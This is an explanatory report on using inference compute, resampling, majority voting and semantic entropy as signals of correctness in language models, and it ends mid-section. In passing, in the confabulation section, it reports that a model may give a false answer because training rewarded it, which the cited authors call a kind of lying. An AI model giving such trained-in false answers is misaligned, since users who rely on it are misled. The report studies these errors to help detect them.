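# Inference compute and resampling as signals of correctness in language models

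## How a model spends computation on an answer

Inference compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation a trained language model uses to answer a query. A developer can use more of it by having the model write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, answer the same question many times, or try again after its first answer is rejected. Drawing a new answer to a question the model has already answered is called resampling.

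Extra computation often raises accuracy, which is why developers pay for it. It also helps researchers guess which answers are wrong without knowing the right ones. They can see, for example, that a model wrote thousands of words about one problem and a single line about another, or that it gave five different answers in five attempts. They are especially interested in catching confabulation, where a model gives an arbitrary wrong answer and would often give a different one if asked again.

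### Sampling and temperature

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random from that distribution. The token joins the text and the process repeats. The standard formula, as *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives it, divides each score z by a number T, the temperature, before the conversion:

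P(token v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at temperature T = 1. At T = 0.5 these become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the most probable token is chosen more often. At T = 2 they become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At T = 0 the software always takes the most probable token instead of sampling.

A single different token early in a response can lead to a different argument and a different conclusion. A model therefore has a distribution of answers to a question, and any response a user sees is one draw from it. In this report, a sample is one complete response, and single-sample accuracy, written p, is the probability that one sample from a given model answers a given question correctly. Researchers estimate p by drawing many samples and calculating the fraction that are correct. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) draw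 at least 30 samples per question for most of their measurements in *The Hot Mess of AI*. Even with 30 samples, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.09 when the true p is 0.5.

A benchmark score is usually the average of p over many questions, so it doesn't show how p varies between them. A score of 80% could come from a model that always gets four-fifths of the questions right and the rest wrong, or from one that has an 80% chance of being right on every question. Real models fall in between. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its reasoning model R1 scored 79.8% on a 2024 mathematics contest when it answered each problem once, while the chance of at least one correct answer in 64 samples was 90.0%. The difference means that R1 was sometimes right and sometimes wrong on some of the problems.

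The value of p also depends on the temperature. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) tracks how the success probability of individual questions changes with temperature, across several models and datasets. It finds that harder questions are less likely to share a temperature at which sampling is efficient, although the trend is weak (logarithmic in hardness). Each value of p is therefore specific to a combination of model, question and sampling setting.

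High temperatures can also degrade the text itself. Even at T = 1, a model occasionally samples a very unlikely token, and earlier work summarised in *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) traced degenerate text to these rare draws. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) tested thirteen models and found that six collapsed between T = 1.0 and T = 1.3. In those six, the share of responses that ran to the length limit or never stated an answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points, while the share that stated a wrong answer did not rise. Resampling at a high temperature to see whether the answers differ may therefore produce mostly broken text.

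### Three ways to spend computation, and what they cost

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the phrase "test-time compute" covers mechanisms that can scale very differently. The three that matter most as signals of correctness are a longer reasoning trace (the text a model generates before its final answer), parallel samples, and retries after a rejection.

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) counts both total tokens, which measure the computation used, and sequential tokens, which the model has to generate one after another and which therefore set the shortest possible wait. For a single trace, the two counts are equal. Sixteen parallel samples of about 8,800 tokens each use about 141,000 tokens in total, but the wait is only as long as the longest sample takes. Retries take longer than parallel samples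 because each attempt starts only after the previous one has been checked, so both counts add up across attempts. Checking the attempts also takes computation and time.

DeepSeek tested R1 on problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024. R1 used an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem and solved 61.8%. It used fewer than 7,000 on the simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. For a question like 1 + 1, it tends to use fewer than 100. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that does not produce a long reasoning trace before answering, generated an average of 711 tokens per problem on the same set and solved 24.7%. Sixteen GPT-4o samples use more tokens than one R1 trace, yet DeepSeek found that majority voting (returning the most common answer) over sixteen samples barely improved GPT-4o's result. This suggests that using tokens for more samples does not help as much as using them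 for longer reasoning, but the two models differ in far more than trace length, so the comparison cannot isolate its effect.

Unlike parallel sampling, retrying requires a verifier to reject the first answer. The verifier may be a set of software tests, a program that checks a proof, or a model. In *SVR* (2026), the model checks its own answer after each attempt, giving a verdict and a confidence. A rule returns the answer only if the verdict is "correct" and the confidence reaches a threshold. Otherwise the model tries again if budget remains. The rule does not use the true answer. The new attempt may revise the old one or start afresh. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) reviews studies which found that models often fail to improve their reasoning when asked to correct it without outside feedback.

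### How models came to write long traces

Long traces are largely a product of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for outcomes and leaves the route to them open. DeepSeek's experiment with R1-Zero, the precursor of R1, is the best-documented case. For each training question the model produced 16 samples at temperature 1. A program gave each sample a reward for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required markers. The training algorithm then compared each sample's reward r with the rest of its group,

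advantage = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

and made the samples with a positive advantage more probable in future. The reward contained no term for length. Over 10,400 training steps the model's accuracy on the 2024 contest went from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer, with more checking of earlier steps and more switching to other approaches.

When DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200 of training, both response length and accuracy jumped. This is some evidence that longer responses improved accuracy, although the two rising together does not prove it. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts that for R1, DeepSeek added a round of training on worked examples of reasoning before the reinforcement learning, partly because R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed languages.

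The model determines the length of such a trace for each question, but an experimenter can also impose a length through a reasoning budget, a setting or limit that makes the model reason for longer or shorter. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), for example, runs every problem at 32 budgets between 500 and 16,000 tokens. A trace that is long because the model had difficulty with the problem may carry information about the answer, but imposing a longer trace mainly shows the effect of the extra length.

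### Ranking answers and stating probabilities

Any of these quantities can serve as a score meant to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Researchers usually evaluate such a score with AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it works for a raw count like the number of tokens in a trace, with the sign reversed if shorter traces are more often correct.

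A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its observed success rate, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence, weighted by group size.

*Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how far a score's ranking of answers and its calibration can diverge. In the example, a model is right 70% of the time, and a score assigns 0.6 to every right answer and 0.5 to every wrong one. The score ranks the answers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But answers marked 0.6 are always right and answers marked 0.5 are always wrong, so the calibration error is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.43. A score that assigns 0.7 to every answer has a calibration error of zero but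 can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Something similar happens with real models. On a test of general knowledge, Devic and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with a version of it that had further training on reasoning traces. The reasoning version ranked its answers better (AUROC 0.789 against 0.730) but had a higher calibration error (0.141 against 0.042). They prefer AUROC for this purpose, and one of their reasons is strong. A statistician can use some questions with known answers to remap a score, which nearly eliminates its calibration error and leaves the ranking largely unchanged. Calibration still matters to a user who has to decide whether a 90% chance of being right is good enough.

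### Between questions and within a question

An AUROC computed over a whole benchmark mixes comparisons between answers to different questions with comparisons between answers to the same question. For example, a model might answer an easy question correctly with p = 0.9, using traces of around 1,000 tokens, and a hard one with p = 0.3, using traces of around 5,000. Even if length is unrelated to correctness within each question, trace length predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.81 when equal numbers of samples from both are pooled, because it distinguishes the easy question from the hard one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that R1-Zero's wrong responses were longer on average than its correct ones, and attributed this to the wrong ones coming more often from harder questions. Agarwal and colleagues try to limit the effect by keeping only questions that have both short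 and long traces. Hägele and colleagues analyze both comparisons, first sorting questions by average reasoning length and then splitting each question's samples at that question's median length.

### What "difficult" means

"Hard question" has three common meanings, and an argument that slides from one to another can go badly wrong.

A question can be defined as hard if the model under study usually gets it wrong, that is, if the model's own p is low. DeepSeek used this definition when it reported that R1 spends more tokens on harder problems. Difficulty in this sense is easy to measure, but it is based on the model's correctness, which is also what a warning signal is supposed to predict. Controlling for it therefore removes most of the variation in correctness that the signal could explain.

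Agarwal and colleagues measure each question's difficulty by the accuracy averaged over all eight of their models, so it depends mainly on other models' success. This makes the measure more independent of the model being evaluated, though models with similar training may do poorly on the same questions.

The third meaning of difficulty is how long a person needs to solve a question, or what share of people succeed. Devic and colleagues mention human solving time and expert ratings as possible measures, but their own test used difficulty levels that an AI model assigned by reading the questions, which fits none of the three meanings. Within those levels, trace length still predicted errors better than chance. This is a weaker result than a within-question comparison would give, because two questions at the same level can differ a lot in how hard they are for a particular model.

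### The tests

The same few benchmarks turn up throughout this research:

- MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems with difficulty ratings from Level 1 to Level 5.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a high-school contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and the 2024 and 2025 papers together supply 60 problems.
- GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, with four options each.
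- MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge across many subjects.
- TriviaQA asks trivia questions that call for a short free-form answer.
- SWE-bench gives a model that can use software tools a real issue from a code repository on GitHub and runs unit tests on the repair.

The answer format affects what we can infer from repeated answers. A GPQA question has only three wrong options, so two wrong answers will often match by luck. An AIME question has 999 possible wrong answers, so two samples that give the same wrong number are unlikely to have matched by chance.

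The strongest models of 2026 score near the ceiling on several of these tests. Some scores were already close in early 2025, when R1 scored 97.3% on MATH-500 and 90.8% on MMLU. R1's MATH-500 score means about 14 wrong answers in one pass through the test, which is very few for studying errors. Much of the evidence therefore comes from smaller or older models that still fail often enough to study, and whether it carries over to the strongest models is partly a guess.

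When a model reasons at length or gives different answers to the same question, the answer may be wrong, the question may be hard (for this model or for everyone), or the model may be erratic. An erratic model's errors vary from sample to sample, where another model would repeat one mistake. Hägele and colleagues call the share of a model's error that comes from this variation error-incoherence. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and a long trace or varied answers alone are not enough to tell which.

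## Agreement among repeated answers

The simplest way to use several samples is to count them. Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced majority voting for reasoning problems in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), and many papers still call the method self-consistency. It has four steps:

1. Draw N samples for the same question, at a temperature above zero.
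2. Extract the final answer from each sample and ignore the reasoning.
3. Put equivalent answers into a common form, so that 26 and 26.00 count as the same answer.
4. Return the answer that the most samples gave.

Agreement is the share of samples that give the winning answer. If seven out of ten samples give the answer 42, the vote returns 42 with an agreement of 0.7. The winning answer can have well under half of the votes, even though the method is called majority voting.

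Choosing the most common answer works best when a question has one right answer in a standard form, like a number or an option letter. When a question has several valid answers, an invalid one can win because the votes split between the valid ones. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* points this out for problems about cause and effect.

### Where the vote converges

As the number of samples N grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives that answer. The vote therefore converges on the model's most probable answer, which is correct only if p, the probability of the correct answer, is higher than the probability of any single wrong answer. This is always true when p is above 0.5, but below 0.5 it depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong answers.

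Take two questions that both have p = 0.4. On Question A, the model gives two different wrong answers with probability 0.3 each. On Question B, it gives only one wrong answer, with probability 0.6. The chance that the vote returns the right answer, with ties broken at random, goes in opposite directions:

| Samples | Question A (wrong answers 0.3 and 0.3) | Question B (one wrong answer at 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
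| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 45% | 32% |
| 101 | about 82% | about 2% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% |

With many samples, agreement settles at 0.4 on Question A and 0.6 on Question B, so agreement is higher on the question that the vote gets wrong.

Voting can return a wrong answer to a real question even when many of the samples are right. In *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) drew 99 samples per trivia question from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. When asked who wrote the novel *Intensity*, the model answered Stephen King 47 times and Dean Koontz, the right answer, 42 times, so the vote returns Stephen King.

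Agreement can still be good evidence of correctness, because wrong answers often differ from one another. On Question A, two samples are both right with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and match on a wrong answer with probability 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, so a matching pair is right 47% of the time. On Question B, a matching pair is right only 31% of the time. On an AIME question where p is again 0.4 but the wrong answers are spread evenly over 60 numbers, two samples match on a wrong number with probability 60 × 0.01² = 0.006, so a matching pair is right 96% of the time.

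These three cases differ in the chance that two wrong answers coincide, which Althoubi (2026) calls the collision index in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. A user who sees only matching answers doesn't know this chance for the question at hand, so deciding how far to trust agreement requires tests on questions with known answers.

### Agreement as a confidence score

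Developers also use agreement to decide which answers to accept. A typical system returns an answer when agreement is high and otherwise passes the question to a stronger model or a person. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested whether agreement is reliable enough for this, using data from 53 students in a graduate computer science course. The students drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1 from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1. They collected 265,000 samples over 394 questions from GPQA Diamond and AIME, and several students often ran the same question.

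Ding measured how agreement relates to the correctness of the majority answer with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 0 when two rankings have no relation and 1 when they are identical. All twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark gave positive correlations, which were generally higher on AIME (0.31 to 0.59) than on GPQA (0.20 to 0.38), as one would expect from GPQA's four options. These values slightly understate the relationship, because a correlation with a right-or-wrong outcome cannot reach 1. Ignoring ties, 0.20 corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.6 and 0.59 to roughly 0.85.

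Agreement was least informative for the largest model, GPT-4.1. On GPQA, its agreement averaged 0.89, against 0.82 for GPT-4.1 mini on the same questions, yet its majority answer was right slightly less often (48% against 52%). At least four-fifths of the samples agreed in 77% of its GPQA runs, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those runs. The corresponding error rate for mini was 36%. When agreement is nearly complete on most questions, it does little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Ding suggests that training after the initial language modelling may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but did not test this explanation.

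A smaller check on Anthropic's Claude models used 10 samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. The correlation was 0.74 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, well above the range for the OpenAI models, and 0.44 for the larger Claude Opus 4.7. Opus had an average agreement of 0.94 but was right on 58% of the questions, compared with 63% for Sonnet.

The student data are limited because the students wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, so their runs are not fully independent. Nobody logged which snapshot of each model answered, or when, and a provider can change the model behind a name. Ding therefore repeated the comparison of GPT-4.1 and mini with logged snapshots, on 48 GPQA questions with 20 samples each. Average agreement was again 0.89 for GPT-4.1 and 0.82 for mini, and both models were right 48% of the time. The correlations were 0.35 and 0.41, a gap too small to distinguish from noise in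 a test of this size. The repeat supports the claim that GPT-4.1 was more consistent without being more accurate, but gives much weaker support to the claim that its agreement was less informative.

High agreement looks far more reliable on easier questions. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, gave 130 prompts to four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5) and drew five samples for each, at temperature 0.7. The prompts were school mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and instructions with a constraint, such as writing a sentence without digits. They measured what they call answer instability, the entropy of the sampled answers:

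U = − Σ_a q(a) log q(a),

where q(a) is the share of samples that gave answer a. U is zero when all five samples agree and largest when all five differ. Semantic entropy is a close relative that first groups answers by meaning.

All five samples agreed in 421 of the 520 combinations of prompt and model, and the answer was wrong in 40 of those cases (9.5%). When at least one sample disagreed, the majority answer was wrong in 61 of 99 cases (61.6%). However, the 40 unanimous errors made up about two-fifths of all errors, and no threshold on disagreement can detect them.

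Unanimous answers in this test were wrong 9.5% of the time, while high-agreement answers from GPT-4.1 on GPQA were wrong 48% of the time. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions, because the models here were wrong on 19% of the cases overall and GPT-4.1 was wrong on 52% of its GPQA questions. The error rate for a threshold like "accept at 80% agreement" therefore isn't fixed, and a developer has to measure it again for each model and type of question.

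The AUROC of answer instability ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By task, it was 0.68 on school mathematics, 0.66 on multiple choice and 0.96 on the constraint prompts. The last figure is not comparable with the others because Arana and colleagues recorded the "answer" to those prompts as whether the response satisfied the constraint, so they calculated instability from the results of the correctness check.

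Agreement predicts correctness much better on open-ended mathematics, where many different wrong answers are possible. Althoubi drew eight samples per problem on MATH-500 from two sizes of the open model Qwen3, each with its reasoning mode on and off. Agreement predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.96 in all four settings. These scores compare answers across different problems, so they partly reflect how well agreement separates easy problems from hard ones.

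### Agreement on a position

On a multiple-choice test, samples can agree on a letter for reasons that have little to do with the answer it labels. Ding tested this by shuffling the options on 48 GPQA questions, 12 for each correct letter. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini each answered every question 50 times in the original order and 50 times in each of two random orders.

Some of the agreement on GPQA comes from a preference for certain positions. If agreement reflected only the content of the options, the majority would usually choose the same content after the options were shuffled. The majority chose the same content in every order on only 35% of the questions for mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Option D, the last position, won about 16% of the majority votes for mini and 15% for GPT-4.1, compared with 25% if all four letters won equally often. This continued after shuffling put different content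 there.

Shuffling also lowered mini's majority accuracy from 50% to 29%, and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. A fixed preference for certain letters can't easily explain these drops, because the correct answers were already spread evenly over the four letters in the original order. With only 48 questions, the confidence intervals overlap, so some of the decline may be due to chance.

Positional agreement is easy to miss because the options normally appear in the same order in every sample. A preference for the third position, option C, then adds votes to the same answer each time and looks like certainty about that answer. If a tester reshuffled the options for each sample and counted votes by content, the same preference would spread the votes across different answers.

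### How voting can hurt most questions while the average rises

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how voting affects accuracy on each question. Bahuguna sampled two small models without reasoning training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, at least 64 times on each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions, and compared the expected accuracy of a 64-sample vote with that of a single sample. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

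This is possible because voting can lower accuracy on a question by at most p when the most common answer is wrong, but can raise it by up to 1 − p when the most common answer is right. Suppose a model faces five questions. On two of them p is 0.55, and on the other three p is 0.2 and some wrong answer is more common. A single sample is right 34% of the time on average. With enough votes, accuracy becomes 100% on two questions and 0% on three, for an average of 40%. Voting lowers accuracy by 20 points on three of the five questions, yet raises the average by six points. In Bahuguna's data, the largest losses were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, while the largest gains were 66 and 70.

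The same arithmetic explains most of the headline result. If every vote had fully converged, average accuracy would equal the share of questions whose most common answer is right. Qwen's average of 36.9% would then mean that its most common answer was wrong on about 63% of the questions, and Llama's 31.3% would mean about 69%. Voting lowers accuracy on all of those questions except the ones where p was already zero. The measured shares of questions where voting lowered accuracy, 56.6% for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, are just below these figures. The result therefore mostly reflects how hard GPQA is for these two models.

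A developer can't rely on agreement to identify the questions where voting hurts. If someone who knew the answers chose the best number of votes for every question, Qwen's accuracy would reach 48.6%. Bahuguna estimates that 10 to 12 points of this improvement over a single sample are real and that the rest comes from choosing the number of votes and scoring the result on the same samples. He then tried a rule that doesn't need the answers. It draws eight samples, returns the leading answer if it has at least three-quarters of the votes, and otherwise draws 64. The rule used 37% fewer samples than always drawing 64 but didn't improve accuracy, reaching 36.8% for Qwen against 36.9%.

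His breakdown by agreement suggests why. When at least three-quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, the leading answer was right more often than at lower agreement, but still only 52.5% of the time. For Llama, the figure was 28.6%, based on only 35 questions, which was slightly lower than at low agreement. Bahuguna leaves the failure of agreement as an open problem. Questions A and B show one way it can happen, since a dominant wrong answer also produces high agreement.

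Another idea is to measure how confident the model was in each vote. For every Qwen sample, Bahuguna computed the difference in log-probability between the option letter the model wrote and the most likely alternative. On questions he held back for the test, samples that disagreed with the majority still had a median difference of at least 20.4, which means odds of hundreds of millions to one in favour of the letter they gave. The reasoning has apparently settled the answer before the model writes the letter.

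This measure also separates comparisons between questions from comparisons between samples for the same question, which an overall AUROC mixes. With all questions pooled, 82.0% of the correct samples had a difference above 10, compared with 76.2% of the wrong ones. Right and wrong samples for the same question did not differ detectably on this measure. Token confidence therefore helped slightly in predicting which questions the model would get right, but not in choosing between samples that disagreed. Althoubi likewise found that weighting votes by confidence gave no reliable gain over a plain vote.

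*When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) also tests small models but gives a much lower estimate of the harm. Across 12 experiments on mathematics, voting replaced a correct greedy answer, the one a model gives at temperature zero, with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of prompts. The study counts only these reversals, whereas Bahuguna counts every drop in the chance of being right, including one from 10% to 0%. The lower estimate is closer to what a user would notice when switching from one greedy answer to a vote.

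### The guessing ceiling

Llama-3-8B's accuracy on GPQA is barely above the 25% expected from random guessing. When a model guesses this often, no confidence score can rank its answers well, because some of its correct answers are lucky guesses. Althoubi gives a formula for the highest AUROC a score can reach.

Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction K of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. A guess is right with probability c, which is 0.25 with four options. The model's accuracy is then

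a = K + (1 − K)c, and therefore K = (a − c) / (1 − c).

Now imagine the best possible score. It gives every known answer a high value, but nothing in the model's output distinguishes a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so it ranks those two at random. To find its AUROC, compare a random correct answer with a random wrong one, which is always an unlucky guess. A random correct answer is a known one with probability K/a, and then it always ranks above the wrong answer. It is a lucky guess with probability (1 − K)c/a, and then it ranks above the wrong answer half the time. Adding the two gives

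best AUROC = K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a.

Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, had an accuracy of 0.386 on GPQA Diamond. Here K = 0.136 / 0.75 = 0.181, so under these assumptions the model could answer only 18% of the questions without guessing. Those answers made up 0.181 / 0.386 = 47% of its correct answers, and lucky guesses made up the other 53%. The best possible AUROC is therefore 0.470 + 0.265 = 0.735. Agreement reached 0.605, which is about 45% of the way from chance (0.5) to that maximum, though only 21% of the way to a perfect score of 1.

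The ceiling rises quickly with accuracy and with the number of options. A model that answers 90% of four-option questions correctly has a ceiling of 0.98. With ten options, an accuracy of 38.6% gives a ceiling of 0.91. On AIME, where a random guess has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, the ceiling is almost 1. AUROCs from GPQA and a mathematics test are therefore not directly comparable.

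The formula gives Llama, with an accuracy of 31.3% after voting, a ceiling of about 0.63, so even a perfect score would not have ranked its answers well. Qwen, at 36.9%, has a ceiling of about 0.72.

The ceiling depends on the assumption that, on each question, a model either always answers correctly or guesses evenly among all the options. A model could instead give the same wrong answer every time. If a model always answered 38.6% of the questions correctly and did this on the rest, it would have the same accuracy as Gemma but no lucky guesses, and a score that could recognise the consistent wrong answers would reach an AUROC of 1. A real model could therefore exceed the ceiling, but none did in Althoubi's data. Agreement stayed at least 0.094 below it in all 16 combinations of a model and a multiple-choice benchmark. Because no result came close to the ceiling, this is only a weak test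 of the assumption.

### Giving more samples to questions with more disagreement

Drawing ten samples is wasteful when the model answers a question the same way every time. Several methods therefore draw a few samples per question first, then use the rest of the sampling budget on questions where those samples disagree.

Nguyen (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning*, starts with two samples per question. He converts their disagreement into an estimate of p, using the entropy H of the answers on a scale from 0 to 1:

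estimated p = e^(−H).

If the two answers match, H is 0 and the estimate is 1. If they differ, H is 1 and the estimate is about 0.37. After m samples, one more sample raises the chance that at least one is correct by p(1 − p)^m, so the method repeatedly gives the next sample to the question with the largest expected gain. When the first two answers match, the expected gain is zero and the question gets no more samples. The questions whose first two answers differ share the remaining budget evenly. For example, with four questions and a budget of 16, the first round uses eight samples. If two questions show disagreement, each gets four more, for a total of six per question.

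Nguyen tested the method on five open models and five benchmarks, mostly in mathematics. At the same total budget, it was on average 2.3 percentage points more accurate than giving every question the same number of samples. With an average of four samples per question, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 59.8% to 62.9%.

Nguyen calls disagreement a difficulty signal. It is a distorted estimate of the model's own p. Two samples differ 66% of the time on Question A and 48% of the time on Question B, even though p is 0.4 on both. Question A looks harder only because its wrong answers are more varied. If the model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, the estimated p is 1 when the true value is 0.

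This mistake does little damage as long as the extra computation goes into more votes. If a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, 50 more votes won't change the result, so stopping early loses nothing. That probably explains why agreement was a good guide to when more votes would be useless, despite the weak correlations in Ding's data. A simulated rule that stopped sampling once a consensus had formed used 19.8 samples per question instead of 50 and had the same error rate, 60.3%.

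The mistake matters more when the extra computation could correct the answer. Arana and colleagues tested a method that samples five answers and, only if they disagree, asks the model to reason step by step and replaces the majority answer with the result. The method used 737,865 tokens, 22.5% fewer than the 951,624 used to redo every question this way. Accuracy was 80.6% with no second attempt, 92.3% with the selective method and 100.0% when the model redid every question.

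The perfect score is surprising because it would require every model to get every multiple-choice question right on the second attempt, after majority accuracies of 60% to 82% on the first. Arana and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain may come from the step-by-step instruction and not from choosing the right questions. But the reported numbers show that the selective method lost accuracy on questions where all five samples agreed on a wrong answer. There were 40 such answers among the 520 cases, which exactly accounts for the missing 7.7 points.

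## Confabulation and the spread of meanings

Most questions call for an answer in words, and the same correct answer can be worded in many ways. A plain count of votes would treat "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" as three different answers. To detect confabulations, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore grouped answers by meaning before measuring how much the meanings varied.

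### Answers that are wrong and arbitrary

"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" defines a confabulation as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it changes with details that should not matter, such as the random seed, the number that fixes the software's random draws. For example, given identical instructions, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong.

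Other errors can look like confabulations in a single response but have different causes. A model trained on text that contains a common misconception may repeat it in every sample. A model may also make the same reasoning mistake every time, or give a false answer because its training rewarded that answer, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as a kind of lying. They exclude these errors from their definition of confabulation and don't claim that their method detects them. An occasional reasoning slip, such as dropping a minus sign in one sample but not the next, is a borderline case. The wrong answer is arbitrary, so it fits the definition, even though the model didn't lack any fact.

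Confabulation is a term from medicine for false statements that patients make, often after brain damage, to fill gaps in memory without meaning to deceive. The clinical term is defined by the cause, a missing memory, and applies even if the story stays the same with each telling, whereas Farquhar and colleagues' definition requires the answer to vary.

### How semantic entropy works

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's answers to one question spread over different meanings. The simplest version, which needs only the text of the answers, has four steps:

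1. Draw N samples for the question. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten at temperature 1.
2. Compare each answer with the first answer in every existing group. Two answers have the same meaning if each entails the other, that is, if the truth of either one guarantees the truth of the other. A second language model judges this with the question in view, so "Paris" can match a full sentence.
3. Add the answer to a group it matches, or start a new group if it matches none.
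4. Calculate the share p_k of the answers in each group k, and then the entropy of these shares, as for answer instability:

H = − Σ_k p_k ln p_k.

Suppose a model answers ten times when asked in which year a bridge opened. Five answers mean 1932, three mean 1934 and two mean 1928. The entropy is

H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats,

a nat being the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. If all ten answers mean 1932, there is one group with a share of 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the entropy is 0. Ten different answers would give ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples.

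The ten identical answers have an entropy of 0 whether or not the bridge opened in 1932, because the calculation doesn't use the true answer.

Semantic entropy uses more information than agreement. Ten samples that split 5 and 5 have the same agreement as the bridge example, 0.5, but an entropy of only 0.69. If five samples agree and the other five all differ, agreement is still 0.5 but the entropy is 1.50. The extra information doesn't help when a wrong answer dominates. With many samples, Question B from the discussion of voting, which the vote gets wrong, has a lower entropy (0.67) than Question A (1.09).

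Semantic entropy also gives one number per question, so it can't show which of the ten answers is right, and any AUROC for it compares answers to different questions.

Farquhar and colleagues' main version weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to its tokens. Because longer answers have lower probabilities, the researchers average the log-probability over the tokens, a correction they admit has little theoretical justification. The simple version performed about as well.

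### The 2024 experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models of 2023: Llama 2 Chat in three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon Instruct in two (7 and 40 billion) and Mistral Instruct (7 billion). The questions came from five datasets:

- TriviaQA, for trivia.
- SQuAD, for general knowledge from Wikipedia.
- BioASQ, for the life sciences.
- NQ-Open, for questions that people had typed into Google.
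- SVAMP, for elementary mathematics problems in words.

They used 400 test questions from each and asked for a one-sentence answer. For every question they also drew one answer at a temperature of 0.1, and GPT-4 marked it right or wrong against a reference answer. They then tested whether the entropy of the ten other samples predicted that mark.

Semantic entropy was compared with three other methods. Naive entropy is calculated from exact token sequences, without grouping them by meaning. In P(True), the model is shown its own sampled answers and asked whether the leading one is true, and the score is the probability of a "true" response. Embedding regression trains a simple classifier to predict correctness from the model's hidden state, the internal numbers from which it computes its next token.

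Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.691 for naive entropy, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for embedding regression. Its average for each model was between 0.78 and 0.81. Semantic entropy and naive entropy start from the same kind of samples, so the gap of about 0.10 between them is good evidence that grouping by meaning helps.

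Farquhar and colleagues also conclude that confabulations are a principal category of model errors. They reason that embedding regression can detect any kind of error but still did worse than a method that detects only arbitrary ones. This argument is weaker because the regression classifier learned from only 400 examples per dataset and may have done badly for lack of data. They also removed the reference passages that come with some of the datasets, partly to induce confabulations, so arbitrary errors may be more common in the test than in ordinary use.

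### Two definitions of confabulation

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) give "confabulation" a different meaning, although Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. They rephrase a question that the model got wrong, change the instructions and vary the sampling settings. If none of these changes produces a right answer and none of the answers expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation, because the knowledge is probably missing from the model or can't be retrieved. If at least one change produces a right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's.

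The two definitions agree on some errors and conflict on others. For a question that the model first answers wrongly and without expressing doubt:

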